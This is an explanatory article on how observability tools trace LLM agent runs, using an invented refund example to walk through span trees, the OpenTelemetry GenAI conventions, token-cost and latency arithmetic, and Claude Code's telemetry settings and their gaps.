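# Tracing what LLM agents do and why they do it: what observability tools record and what they still miss

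## Traces, spans and three questions about an agent run

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, in which the model calls tools, such as a database search or a code interpreter, and reads their results until the task ends. Developers use agents to write software, answer customers, do research and operate computers. One task may involve many steps and several agents. Tracing records those steps so that a person can later reconstruct the run, find where it went wrong and see what it cost.

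Most methods for tracing agents come from monitoring ordinary web services. They work well for recording the sequence of events but less well for finding the reasons behind it. In conventional software, a programmer wrote the rule that selects the next step, and anyone with the code can look it up. In an agent, the next step depends on what the model generates, and no line of code explains why the model called one tool rather than another.

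### The model, the harness and the subagent

A language model on its own answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns it into an agent. When a task needs something from outside the model, the model generates a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The harness runs the function and puts the result in the model's next prompt.

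Usage of these words varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, reports the common formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. It also gives a narrower sense, in which the harness is only the execution loop and "scaffolding" covers the prompts, tool descriptions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats harness and scaffold as synonyms. The strictest definition comes from *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), under which a system is an agent harness if and only if it has four elements at runtime:

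- an agent loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation
- a tool interface
- context management, which decides what text enters and leaves the model's window
- control mechanisms, such as limits and checks

The broad sense suits tracing best, because code can write a record at each of these elements. The loop determines when a model call begins and ends, the tool interface handles every argument and result, and context management determines the exact text the model receives. None of the four elements has access to what happens inside the model.

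A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It has its own model and instructions, and Hugging Face notes that the calling agent need not know how it works internally. To the caller, a subagent therefore looks much like a tool that takes a request and returns an answer. But to produce that answer, the subagent makes its own model and tool calls and may start more subagents, and the caller may receive only the final message.

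### Logs, spans and traces

The simplest record of running software is a log, a series of timestamped messages. A typical line has a time, a process number and a phrase such as "Started GET". OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such records. Its *Observability primer* points out that log lines usually lack context, such as where in the program they were called from. If an agent serves two customers at once, the log mixes lines from both, and a reader has to guess which tool call was for which customer.

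A span is the record of one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. It holds a name, a start time, an end time, attributes describing the operation, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent span. A trace is the set of all spans that share one trace identifier. The worked example in OpenTelemetry's *Traces* has three spans. One, called "hello", has an empty parent field because it is the root span, which covers the whole operation. The other two have the identifier of "hello" in their parent fields. A program can rebuild the hierarchy from these fields alone, even if the three records came from different machines. OpenTelemetry describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never loop back. The parent links usually form a tree, since each span has at most one parent.

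Span trees come from the tracing of distributed web services. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw only the total delay could not tell which service caused it. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described Google's solution. Each request carried identifiers from server to server, and every remote call became a span with a pointer to its parent.

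Tools built for LLM applications keep this structure but fill it with different content. Langfuse's *Tracing*, the guide to one such tool, defines a trace as a structured record of what an application did for a single request. As a rule of thumb, each invocation of the system gets one trace, and a "session" groups the traces of a longer conversation. Langfuse calls each step an observation and gives model calls, document retrieval and tool calls their own types, so a reader can quickly pick out the model calls. It reserves "span" for general processes, which can confuse newcomers because OpenTelemetry uses the term for every one of those steps.

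### An invented example: the refund

The following run is invented. A customer asks a shop's support agent to refund an order that arrived 20 days ago. The shop's current policy allows refunds within 30 days. The policy it replaced allowed them within 14 days.

The first model call, M1, takes 2.0 seconds, reads 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and generates 200. M1 requests an order lookup and a subagent to check the refund policy, and the harness starts both in parallel. The lookup takes 0.5 seconds. The subagent's first model call, M2 (1.0 second, 3,000 tokens in and 100 out), requests a policy search, which takes 1.0 second and returns the superseded policy. The subagent's second call, M3 (2.0 seconds, 5,000 in and 300 out), uses that policy to write a message telling the main agent that the order is too old for a refund. The final call, M4 (1.5 seconds, 5,000 in and 200 out), receives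 input that includes the order record and the subagent's message. It generates a polite but wrong refusal, and no step reports an error.

If the harness itself takes no measurable time, the span tree looks like this:

```
support agent (root)              0.0–7.5 s
├─ M1  model call                 0.0–2.0 s    4,000 in / 200 out
├─ order lookup                   2.0–2.5 s
├─ policy-checking subagent       2.0–6.0 s
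│  ├─ M2  model call              2.0–3.0 s    3,000 in / 100 out
│  ├─ policy search               3.0–4.0 s
│  └─ M3  model call              4.0–6.0 s    5,000 in / 300 out
└─ M4  model call                 6.0–7.5 s    5,000 in / 200 out
```

The eight spans show that the order lookup did not delay the customer, because the subagent was still running when the lookup ended. The subagent took 4.0 of the 7.5 seconds. M4 began only after both results had come back.

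The mistake does not show up in the span statuses. OpenTelemetry gives every span one of three statuses, Unset, Error or Ok, and the default, Unset, means that the operation completed without an error. All eight spans would be Unset, because the search did return a document and M4 did return text. "Error" covers events like a crashed server, not a well-formed answer based on an obsolete rule, so an engineer who filters the day's traces for errors will not see this one.

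### What happened, what reason was given, what caused the outcome

A manager who hears of the refusal might ask three different things about it.

"What happened?" is the only one of the three questions that a reader can answer from the span tree, which records the operations and their order, nesting and durations. If the harness also saved inputs and outputs, the manager can open the policy search and find the 14-day rule. An agent's closing message is a poor guide to events. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. If M4 had promised the customer a refund, the absence of any span for a payment operation would have been the first sign that no money had moved.

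What reason did the agent give? Suppose M4's text includes the sentence "Your order is outside our 14-day refund period." This stated reason is in the content of the model's output. The shape of the tree doesn't reveal it, because a refusal that gave another reason, or none, could produce the same eight spans with the same timings.

Asking what caused the outcome means asking what would have had to be different for the customer to get the money. The obvious candidate is the superseded policy, by way of the subagent's message, but the tree has no edge for that link. It shows the subagent and M4 as siblings under the root, related only in that one ended before the other began.

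Sigelman and colleagues describe the edge between a span and its parent as causal, which is accurate in their setting because the parent operation made the call that started the child. The word can mislead in the refund case, which requires a stronger claim about which parts of M4's input changed what M4 generated.

### Instrumented, declared and inferred records

To distinguish these claims, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose labelling every link in a record of a run by its origin in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents. Instrumented links come from the harness or other running software, and anyone can reproduce them from the log alone. Declared links come from the agent's own reports about itself, such as citations it generated. A person or a model assigns inferred links afterwards, and a program computes derived links from the finished graph. The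 survey ranks declared links as the weakest, because a generated citation may not support the sentence it accompanies.

The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from fifteen starting papers, without an independent second coder, and 17 of them had not passed peer review. This limits it as evidence about the state of the field, but it does not affect the three labels, which are based on how a record is produced. The labels apply to the refund as follows.

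| Statement about the run | Origin |
|---|---|
| The subagent returned a message at 6.0 s | Instrumented |
| The harness included that message in M4's input | Instrumented |
| M4 refused because the order was outside the 14-day period (M4's own explanation) | Declared |
| M4 would have granted the refund if the subagent's message had been different | Inferred |

The easiest mistake in reading a trace is to infer the last row from the second. Wang and colleagues separate the two with named relations. A step *uses* an item if the harness supplied the item to the step. A step *depends on* an item if the step would have behaved differently, for example by having different arguments, had the item been absent or different. A model call may use ten retrieved passages but depend on only one of them. The log shows which items a step used, but even a complete log cannot establish which ones it depended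 on.

Suppose either of two models could have produced M4. The first takes the subagent's message into account and would have granted the refund if the message had been favourable. The second misreads the delivery date in the order record and would have refused whatever the subagent reported. Given the input that M4 actually received, both produce the same refusal, and their traces match in every span, timestamp and token. The trace therefore can't show whether the outcome depended on the subagent, because the difference lies in what each model would have done with an input it never received. Counterfactual tests supply that input and record what the model does.

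A more detailed log would not help either, since recording every token yields no new information about dependence. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that a team that must later explain an agent's actions keep logging at the level of steps and spend its budget on the ability to replay runs. They also warn that dependence does not always pass down a chain. M3's message may depend on the superseded policy, and M4's refusal on M3's message, without the refusal depending on the policy. Given the current policy, M3 might have written a different message that still led M4 to refuse.

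An exception is when the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, such as retrying a failed call. The cause is in the harness's code, so the harness can log it directly. The start of the subagent is arguably such a case, at least in part, because M1's output contained a request and the harness runs requests in the model's output. But the log does not explain why M1 generated the request, just as it does not explain M4.

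The model's own text may not fill the gap. Many models generate a chain of thought, text that comes before the answer or tool call and reads like someone working through a problem. M4's might read "the policy check found a 14-day limit, the order is 20 days old, so I must refuse". The model generates this passage token by token, by the same kind of numerical computation that then generates the refusal, and nothing in the process guarantees that the words describe the computation. A log of the passage is an instrumented record that the model generated those words, but as an account of why the model refused, the passage is a declared record, like the generated citation.

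The model reads its chain of thought as it generates the rest of its output, so the passage may well have shaped the refusal. Whether it did is again a question of dependence. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the model's answer is determined before the chain of thought begins. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) argues from earlier experiments that written chains frequently diverge from the computation behind the answer. Wang and colleagues observe that a model can also cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. In M4's case, the sentence about the 14-day limit gives the manager a good hypothesis about the reason for the refusal, but the trace of this run cannot confirm it.

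## How execution, tokens, cost and latency are recorded

The refund tree has eight spans because the example assumes that some code opened and closed a span at every step. In a real system, the developer has to choose where to put that code, and the choice determines which of the eight spans exist. The four usual places inside the application's own path are the agent framework, the library that calls the model, a gateway between the application and the model, and the model provider's own servers.

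### Four places to attach the recording

An agent framework, such as LangChain or CrewAI, is a library that supplies a ready-made harness. Many frameworks accept callbacks, functions that the framework runs when a step starts or ends. One callback opens a span and another closes it. Since the framework starts every agent and tool, callbacks can produce the whole refund tree with its nesting. They miss anything the application does without the framework, such as a direct model call added to shorten long emails. They can also hide detail. If the model library retries a failed request twice before it succeeds, callbacks around the whole call record one slow step instead of three attempts.

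OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some frameworks have built-in instrumentation and others depend on integration with outside tools. Integration involves finding suitable extension points, mapping the framework's operations to standard names, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents on its Claude models, has built-in tracing. According to its documentation, the SDK runs the Claude Code program as a separate process, which can write a span for each turn, model request and tool call. The tool span has one child span for the wait for a person's permission and another for the execution, so a minute spent waiting for someone to click "allow" isn't mistaken for a slow tool. A recorder on the provider's servers couldn't separate the wait from the execution, because the wait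 happens on the developer's side.

A developer who uses no framework can wrap the model library instead. The wrapper replaces the function that sends a request with one that records the time, calls the original function, copies the token counts from the response and closes the span. This usually takes a line or two of setup. In the refund example, it would produce spans only for M1, M2, M3 and M4. The policy search would appear only as a one-second gap between M2 and M3, although its result would be in M3's input if the wrapper saved inputs. Unless other code has opened a span for the whole run, the four calls have no common parent and are recorded as four unrelated traces.

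A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its model calls, often to manage keys and spending limits. Recording at the gateway works for programs in any language, and the only change to each program is the address it sends requests to. TrueFoundry sells such a gateway, and its *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes how the gateway exports traces and metrics in OpenTelemetry's format. A gateway would handle the same four model calls as the wrapper, plus each retry as a separate request. The order lookup would not pass through the gateway because it goes to the shop's database. The gateway's records would not show that M2 came from a subagent unless the application sent identifiers with the request.

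Some model providers also export telemetry. Anthropic, for example, has separate OpenTelemetry documentation for the Claude API. A provider's record can cover requests from programs that nobody instrumented, and its token counts are the ones used for billing. But the provider has no record of a request that fails before reaching it, and its timings exclude network time between the customer and the provider. If the harness runs on the customer's machines, the provider sees a tool's result only when it arrives in the next prompt.

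Teams often combine these methods. Framework callbacks record the structure, and a gateway records the calls that the framework missed, but most model calls are then recorded twice. None of the four methods shows what a tool's program did to files or the network while it ran. Recording that activity requires tracing at the operating-system level.

### The names in the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions

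Even when two of these recorders produce valid spans, a single query may not be able to read both, for instance if one stores a count as "prompt tokens" and the other as "input tokens". TrueFoundry's Wang explains that OTLP, OpenTelemetry's transfer protocol, moves telemetry between systems but does not define what the fields mean. The semantic conventions for generative AI, or GenAI conventions, are meant to do that. The database company Greptime (2026) traces them to April 2024, when OpenTelemetry set up a special interest group for the subject. The group first covered model calls and later added agents, tools, content capture and quality evaluation.

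By then other projects, including the widely used instrumentation sets OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, each had their own names. The May edition of *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly digest from the monitoring company Datadog, reports a new component that translates both sets of names into the OpenTelemetry ones. It runs in the Collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards telemetry, so a team can switch to the OpenTelemetry names without changing the code that writes the spans.

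OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* divides the standard into spans, metrics and events. Every span has an operation name, which is usually `chat` for a model call. Older text completion, multimodal generation and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text for search) have other names. The name is `execute_tool` for running a tool and can be `retrieval` for fetching documents.

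Agents have two main operations, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines. `create_agent` describes the setting up of an agent and usually applies to remote services that host agents. `invoke_agent` describes one use of an agent, whether it runs remotely or inside the same program. An agent that a team creates once and uses a thousand times would have one `create_agent` span and a thousand `invoke_agent` spans. Wang also lists `invoke_workflow`, for a larger process that may link several agents or steps, and `plan`. Under these names the refund tree would read:

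```
invoke_agent support-agent
├─ chat example-model                (M1)
├─ execute_tool order_lookup
├─ invoke_agent policy-checker
│  ├─ chat example-model             (M2)
│  ├─ execute_tool policy_search
│  └─ chat example-model             (M3)
└─ chat example-model                (M4)
```

The details of each call are in its attributes. A span for M4, with invented names for the model and provider, might contain these:

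```
gen_ai.operation.name            chat
gen_ai.provider.name             example-provider
gen_ai.request.model             example-model
gen_ai.response.model            example-model-2026-08
gen_ai.response.finish_reasons   ["stop"]
gen_ai.usage.input_tokens        5000
gen_ai.usage.output_tokens       200
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every attribute a requirement level. Only the operation and the provider are always Required. The requested model and the error type are Conditionally Required, the model whenever it is available and the error type if the call failed. Token counts are Recommended, so a span can follow the standard without them. The table of attributes for a model call includes no price, so any dollar figure on a dashboard was calculated later or comes from a vendor's own extension.

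The requested and responding models have separate attributes because a provider may answer a request for a general model name with a particular dated version. The finish reason, which is easy to misread, records only why the model stopped generating. It is "stop" for a normal end and "length" when the reply hit its token limit, so a reply that breaks off mid-sentence can have a normal status and a finish reason of "length". M4's "stop" means that its reply ended normally and doesn't explain why it refused the refund.

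Metrics are running counts and distributions over many calls. The conventions define metrics for token usage and operation duration, and version 1.41.0 added measures for streamed replies in May 2026, according to Datadog. A metric can show that token use doubled on Tuesday, but finding the customer whose run caused it requires a trace.

Events are timestamped records that can be sent separately from the span. One event records the details of a model call, including its inputs and outputs. Another, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, records an evaluator's score and explanation. As Wang points out, OpenTelemetry only provides a place to record the score. Another program or a person has to judge whether the refusal was correct.

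### Why prompts and outputs need a switch

By default, a trace that follows the conventions contains no text from the conversation. The attributes for input messages, output messages and system instructions are all Opt-In, so an instrumentation records them only if the user asks. OpenTelemetry warns that the message attributes are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the standard, already required any instrumentation that could capture prompts and completions to let users turn this off, citing privacy and data size among the reasons.

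Both apply to the refund. M4's input includes a customer's order record, and a shop may let its support system hold that record but not let a monitoring vendor keep a copy. The input is also large because the harness resends much of the same text with every model call. The four calls read 17,000 tokens in total, far more text than their timings and counts take up. The list of available tools can also be long, and OpenTelemetry advises against recording it by default.

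Anthropic applies the same rule in the Claude Agent SDK. The telemetry includes durations, model names and tool names, but it includes the content that the agent reads and writes only if someone sets further variables. Anthropic advises leaving them unset unless the monitoring system is approved to store that data.

Because content capture is off by default, the refund's trace contains the 14-day rule only if the team switched capture on before the run. Otherwise, the trace records a 1.0-second search but not what it returned. Turning capture on after the complaint adds content only to the traces of later runs.

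The event for model-call details can carry the content separately from the trace, so a team could send timings to a vendor and keep the content in its own storage for a shorter period. Wang notes that not every programming language supports the event yet. He also recommends that, before turning capture on, a team decide where full content may go, what to filter out, how long to keep it and who may read it.

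### Whether the standard is stable

As of autumn 2026, the GenAI conventions have no stable release, although Shah (2026), a consultant, reported in the 22 June article *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* that OpenTelemetry had stabilised them that month.

OpenTelemetry's specification pages for its GenAI conventions had the status "Development" in spring 2026. On 5 May, OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for these conventions (OpenTelemetry, 2026), which had 123 open issues later that month. In June, Datadog reported that all the GenAI definitions had moved there in version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. The old pages became stubs, and OpenTelemetry's notice, *Moved*, directs readers to the new repository.

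A copy of the OpenTelemetry repository's front page from 7 June says "No releases published" and has "TODO" in place of the schema's address. That copy predates Shah's article by two weeks, so a release could have come in between, but Wang found no official release as of 21 August. His article, published on 6 October, still lists the status as Development. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention the June move but no stable GenAI release after it.

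Shah's code sample also suggests that the conventions were not frozen. It uses the attribute `gen_ai.system`, which Greptime lists among the names that later versions replaced, and it writes `usage.input_tokens` without the `gen_ai.` prefix. A guide to a newly frozen standard would be unlikely to get its field names wrong. Shah may have mistaken the move for a release. Datadog says the move was meant to let the group change the conventions at its own pace, without waiting for the main release cycle, which is close to the opposite of freezing them.

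Many developers use the conventions anyway, but they have to keep track of versions. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, instrumentations built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default, and users can set an environment variable to get the newest experimental names. Two services in one company can therefore follow the plan and still record the same fact under different names. A dashboard that queries only the newer name will omit calls recorded under the old one, and its totals will be too low without any error message.

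### What the refund cost

Model providers charge by the token, with different prices for different classes of token. Input is usually cheaper than output. Input that the provider has recently processed and kept in a cache is cheaper still, because the provider can reuse part of the earlier computation. Some providers also charge for writing to the cache. The model cost of a run is the sum, over all its calls, of each class's token count times its price:

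```
cost of a call =  (input − cache reads − cache writes) × input price
                +  cache reads   × cache-read price
                +  cache writes  × cache-write price
                +  output        × output price

cost of a run  =  the sum of these over every model call
```

The subtraction in the first line is there because OpenTelemetry defines the input count as including cached tokens.

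Take invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no caching.

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4,000 | 200 | $0.010 |
| M2 (subagent) | 3,000 | 100 | $0.007 |
| M3 (subagent) | 5,000 | 300 | $0.013 |
| M4 | 5,000 | 200 | $0.012 |
| Whole run | 17,000 | 800 | $0.042 |

The subagent accounts for $0.020, nearly half the total. Input accounts for $0.034 of the total, even though output costs five times as much per token, because the agents process about 21 input tokens for every output token. Shortening the prompts would therefore reduce the cost of handling a refund more than shortening the replies would.

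Caching could lower the cost, since M4's prompt probably begins with the same instructions and customer message as M1's. Suppose 3,000 of M4's 5,000 input tokens come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, with no charge for writing to the cache. Those tokens then cost $0.0006 instead of $0.006, so M4's cost falls from $0.012 to $0.0066 and the run costs $0.0366.

Cached tokens are easy to miscount because providers' interfaces do not all report them in the same way. A program that charges the full price for all 5,000 tokens and then adds the cached 3,000 calculates a cost of $0.0426 for the run, which is 16 per cent too much. A program can also charge too little if the provider reports only the 2,000 uncached tokens as input and the instrumentation copies that number into the input field unchanged. The formula then subtracts 3,000 from 2,000 and applies the uncached price to minus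 1,000 tokens. OpenTelemetry therefore specifies that instrumentations should use the provider's total where one exists and otherwise add up the different types. Reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working toward its answer, raise a similar problem. Version 1.41.0 added a separate count for them, and anyone who adds it to the output count has to check first that the output count does not already include it.

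The formula covers only model use. If the policy search ran on a paid service, the figure for its fee would have to come from another source.

A business may also want to know which customer a cost belongs to. Anthropic warns that the identity attributes in the Agent SDK's telemetry describe the credential the application uses to call Anthropic, so if one support service handles 10,000 customers, all their runs have the same identity. The developer has to add the customer's identifier to each run, and Anthropic's documentation includes an example that does this for every request.

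### Where the 7.5 seconds went

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* begins with an agent that spent 45 seconds on a simple question and asks whether the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries caused the delay. A span tree suits this kind of question, provided the reader doesn't simply add up the durations.

The refund's four model calls and two tool calls took 2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5 seconds, for a total of 8.0 seconds. The customer waited only 7.5 seconds because the half-second order lookup ran while the subagent was working. Adding the subagent's own span to the total would count 4.0 seconds twice, since that span consists entirely of M2, the policy search and M3.

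The critical path, the chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before, determines how long a run takes. In the refund, it runs through M1, M2, the policy search, M3 and M4, which took 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 7.5 seconds. Only a change on this path can make the run faster. If M3 took half as long, the customer would get an answer a second earlier. The order lookup would delay the answer only if it took more than 4.0 seconds.

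The customer's wait can be shorter than the run, because many applications stream a reply, displaying each piece of text as it arrives. OpenTelemetry has one attribute for whether a call was streamed and another for the time to the first chunk. If M4's first words arrived after 0.4 seconds, the customer would start reading at 6.4 seconds, although the run would still last 7.5 seconds. The time to the first chunk is of little use for M3, since no one reads the subagent's message until it is complete.

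### How the numbers go wrong

The arithmetic is correct only if every call has a span and every span has the right counts. In practice, spans can be missing or have wrong counts, usually without an error message.

**Missing usage data.** The provider sends token counts with its response, so a call that fails or that the user aborts may have none, as Anthropic says of the Agent SDK's spans. Suppose M3 had failed after reading its 5,000 tokens, then succeeded on a second attempt. The failed attempt might have cost $0.010 for input, depending on the provider's billing rules, but the trace would have no token count from which to calculate that. If a program treats the missing count as zero, the total it reports may be too low, so it should mark the cost of the failed attempt as unknown.

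Tools that display costs multiply token counts by prices from a table that somebody has to keep up to date. If the input price had fallen from $3 to $2 per million tokens but the table still listed $3, the refund would appear to cost $0.059, 40 per cent above the true figure. A tool can also use the wrong row of the table if it looks up the model that was requested instead of the one that responded. A team can correct either mistake later if it has kept the token counts and model names, but not if it has stored only the dollar amount.

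**Double counting.** OpenTelemetry recommends token counts on agent spans as well as on model calls, so a sum over all spans can count the same tokens more than once. If each agent span in the refund has the total for everything beneath it, the root has 17,000 input and 800 output tokens and the subagent has 8,000 and 400. Summing the counts over all eight spans gives 42,000 input and 2,000 output tokens and a cost of $0.104, about two and a half times the real one. Summing only the model-call spans avoids this, unless a framework callback and a wrapped library have each recorded the same call. Those duplicates can be found by matching the provider's response identifier if both spans include it.

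**Sampling.** Storing every trace is expensive, so many systems keep only a fraction. If the shop keeps one run in ten at random, it can estimate its total cost by multiplying the cost of those runs by ten, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it didn't keep the trace of the run behind a given complaint.

A sampler that decides whether to keep a span when it starts can use only what is known by then. OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that instrumentations should supply at that point: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. Token counts and errors do not exist yet, so the sampler cannot select expensive or failed runs. Tail sampling waits until the trace is largely complete and can select by cost, duration or error. Until then it must hold the spans in memory, and according to Datadog, a Collector that restarts loses them. A rule that keeps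 only traces with errors would also have discarded the refund's trace, which contains no errors.

**Truncation.** OpenTelemetry allows instrumentations to shorten the messages they record. A reader who sees only the first part of M4's input may wrongly conclude that the model never received the subagent's message. The token count can help detect this, because it normally comes from the provider and covers the full prompt. A recorded input of a few hundred words with a count of 5,000 tokens indicates that some of the input is missing from the record.

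By default, if the server receiving the Claude Agent SDK's telemetry is unreachable or rejects the data, the Claude Code process drops the telemetry without raising an error in the application, and the agent carries on as normal. This is reasonable for the customer, who should not lose a refund because a monitoring server is down, but the developer may not notice the missing telemetry for weeks. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_OTEL_DIAG_STDERR=1` passes export errors back to the application. It requires Claude Code 2.1.179 or later.

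Data can also be lost when the connection works. By default, the SDK sends traces every 5 seconds and metrics every 60. On a normal exit it tries to send the remaining data within a short time limit, but if something kills the process first, that data is lost. If the refund agent had used these defaults, with the timers starting at the beginning of the run, the export at 5 seconds would have included only the spans finished by then: M1, the order lookup, M2 and the policy search. If the hosting system had then killed the process as soon as M4 replied, the trace would be missing M3, M4, the subagent and the root, and no metrics would have been sent. The run would appear to have stopped after the policy search and cost $0.017, although the customer had received a complete reply. Shorter export intervals reduce this risk.

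An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, as OpenTelemetry's blog pointed out in November 2026. To tell which, a team needs a count from a source that does not use the same export path. The team can get token counts from the provider's usage figures and the number of refund requests from the shop's database. Suppose the system should have kept every trace on a given day. If the database has 1,000 requests for that day and the backend has 940 traces, 60 runs went unrecorded.

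## What current observability tools cover

Most teams install a recorder rather than write their own, so the product's makers have already decided which steps get a span and whether the trace includes any text. Some products write traces, others receive and display them, and several do both. A dashboard can't show the 14-day rule if the program that ran the refund's policy search never recorded it.

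The details of these tools change quickly. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, mentions changes in more than fifteen numbered versions, some of which altered what a span contains or how much a run appeared to cost. A comparison of products is therefore accurate only as of the dates of the documentation it uses.

### The spans of one Claude Code run

As of 10 October 2026, Claude Code can export metrics, events and traces. All telemetry is off until someone sets an environment variable. Traces are in beta and need a second variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA=1`, so a team can have a working cost chart but no spans. According to Anthropic's documentation of 20 November, the Claude Agent SDK runs the same program and emits the same data.

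Each prompt from a user opens a `claude_code.interaction` span, and the model requests and tool calls that follow become its children. If the shop had built its support agent on the SDK, the refund would look like this:

```
claude_code.interaction
├─ claude_code.llm_request                 M1
├─ claude_code.tool                        order lookup
│  ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user
│  └─ claude_code.tool.execution
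├─ claude_code.tool                        starts the subagent
│  ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user
│  ├─ claude_code.tool.execution
│  ├─ claude_code.llm_request              M2
│  ├─ claude_code.tool                     policy search
│  │  ├─ claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user
│  │  └─ claude_code.tool.execution
│  └─ claude_code.llm_request              M3
└─ claude_code.llm_request                 M4
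```

The original tree had eight spans and this one has 14, because each of the three tool calls has one child span for the permission wait and another for the execution. The subagent has no span of its own, and its work appears under the tool call that started it.

When a tool fails, Claude Code sets the Error status on the execution span. The parent tool span always ends as Unset, so an engineer who searches only the tool spans for errors won't find any.

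By default, Claude Code retries a failed model request up to ten times. It marks each attempt on the request's trace span but writes an error event only after it gives up. If M3 fails twice and then succeeds, the events show only one slow, successful request, while the trace also shows the two failures.

If a person rejects a tool call, Claude Code logs the decision but no tool result, so a count of results omits rejected calls. Model refusals also need their own query. When Claude declines a request, for instance because of its limits on cyber or biological topics, the refusal arrives as a successful response, and Claude Code logs it as `api_refusal` instead of an error. M4's message refusing the customer a refund would not produce that event, because it is ordinary text.

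### Splitting the cost by subagent, skill and tool server

After each model request, Claude Code adds the request's estimated cost in dollars to a counter. Labels on the counter let a team split the total by model, subagent type, skill and MCP server. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. An MCP server is a program that offers Claude Code outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

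Suppose the order lookup and the policy search run on two MCP servers. At the token prices used earlier for the refund, the counter would assign $0.022 to the main agent and $0.020 to the subagent. To split cost by server, Claude Code labels each request with the server whose result it consumed. M3's $0.013 goes to the policy server, M4's $0.012 goes to the order server, and the remaining $0.017 goes to neither. These figures cover each request's whole prompt and reply, not the cost of running the servers. The order record may account for only a small part of M4's $0.012.

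By default, Claude Code replaces the names of user-configured servers and subagents with "custom", so the shop would see one entry of $0.025 for both servers and could not tell them apart. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` restores the real names, although before version 2.1.273 the counter kept the placeholders even with this setting.

Anthropic describes the cost figures as approximations and refers customers to their provider for billing data. Before version 2.1.214, Claude Code overcounted streamed responses that reported their usage in several pieces, so a response in three pieces counted about three times. Before version 2.1.222, it also put the MCP server label on every request after an MCP call, whether or not the request used the result. After an upgrade to that version, a chart of cost per server falls even if spending stays the same.

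Two of the token counts are easy to misread:

- The event that marks the end of a subagent has a field called `total_tokens`, which covers only the subagent's last model request. For the refund it would be 5,300, the size of M3, although the subagent used 8,400 tokens. Anthropic recommends using the token counter for such totals.
- Claude Code's input count leaves out cached tokens, unlike OpenTelemetry's. It does not use the standard attribute name for this number, so the total goes wrong only if someone copies it into the standard field without adding the cached tokens back.

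Teams that use Claude through Anthropic can check the counter against a source independent of their own telemetry. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announce a Usage and Cost Analytics API, in beta since 29 October 2026, which reports tokens and cost by model, workspace, API key and the user or service account behind each request. If the refund agent has its own API key, the shop can compare the two totals each month. The announcement doesn't list breakdowns by skill or subagent, so the shop still depends on Claude Code's estimate for those.

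### Tool outputs that never reach the trace

Claude Code's traces leave out what a tool returned unless someone sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1`, which adds an event named `tool.output` to the tool's span.

Before Claude Code version 2.1.283, even that setting covered only the four built-in tools that read, write and edit files and run shell commands. Writing and editing also required the tool-details setting. The trace contained no output from MCP tools such as the policy search. Since that version, Claude Code has also recorded the output of MCP tools, web searches and web page fetches, so Anthropic has closed the largest part of the gap.

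Some outputs are still missing. Claude Code writes the event only when a call returns successfully, so a tool that raises an error leaves no output. It also records no output for reading an image or a PDF, or for a web search that it moved to the background while the search ran. By default, Claude Code shortens outputs over 60 KB, but it stores the original length next to the shortened text so that a reader can tell something is missing.

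Claude Code also doesn't record the output of the tool that starts a subagent, so the refund message "this order is too old for a refund" would not appear on that tool's span. Claude Code can instead log the text of each model response, which includes M3's message, and the full body of each request, which for M4 includes the message as the model received it. Both settings are off by default, and request bodies are cut at 60 KB unless the team has Claude Code save them as files.

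### The Claude Platform export

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a separate export for developers who build on Claude with their own code. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) lists three sources for the exported data: the Messages API, which programs use to send model requests; Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for the developer; and the Claude SDKs, the libraries programs use to call Claude.

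Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, explains that two recorders are involved. One runs inside the developer's program as part of the SDK, in seven programming languages. The other runs on Anthropic's side, and an administrator turns it on in the Claude Console, Anthropic's web dashboard. Their coverage differs:

- Anthropic's servers run some tools themselves, such as web search. Only the API recorder covers these.
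- Tools on the developer's side, such as the shop's order lookup, appear only in SDK traces, and only if the SDK's tool runner executes them.
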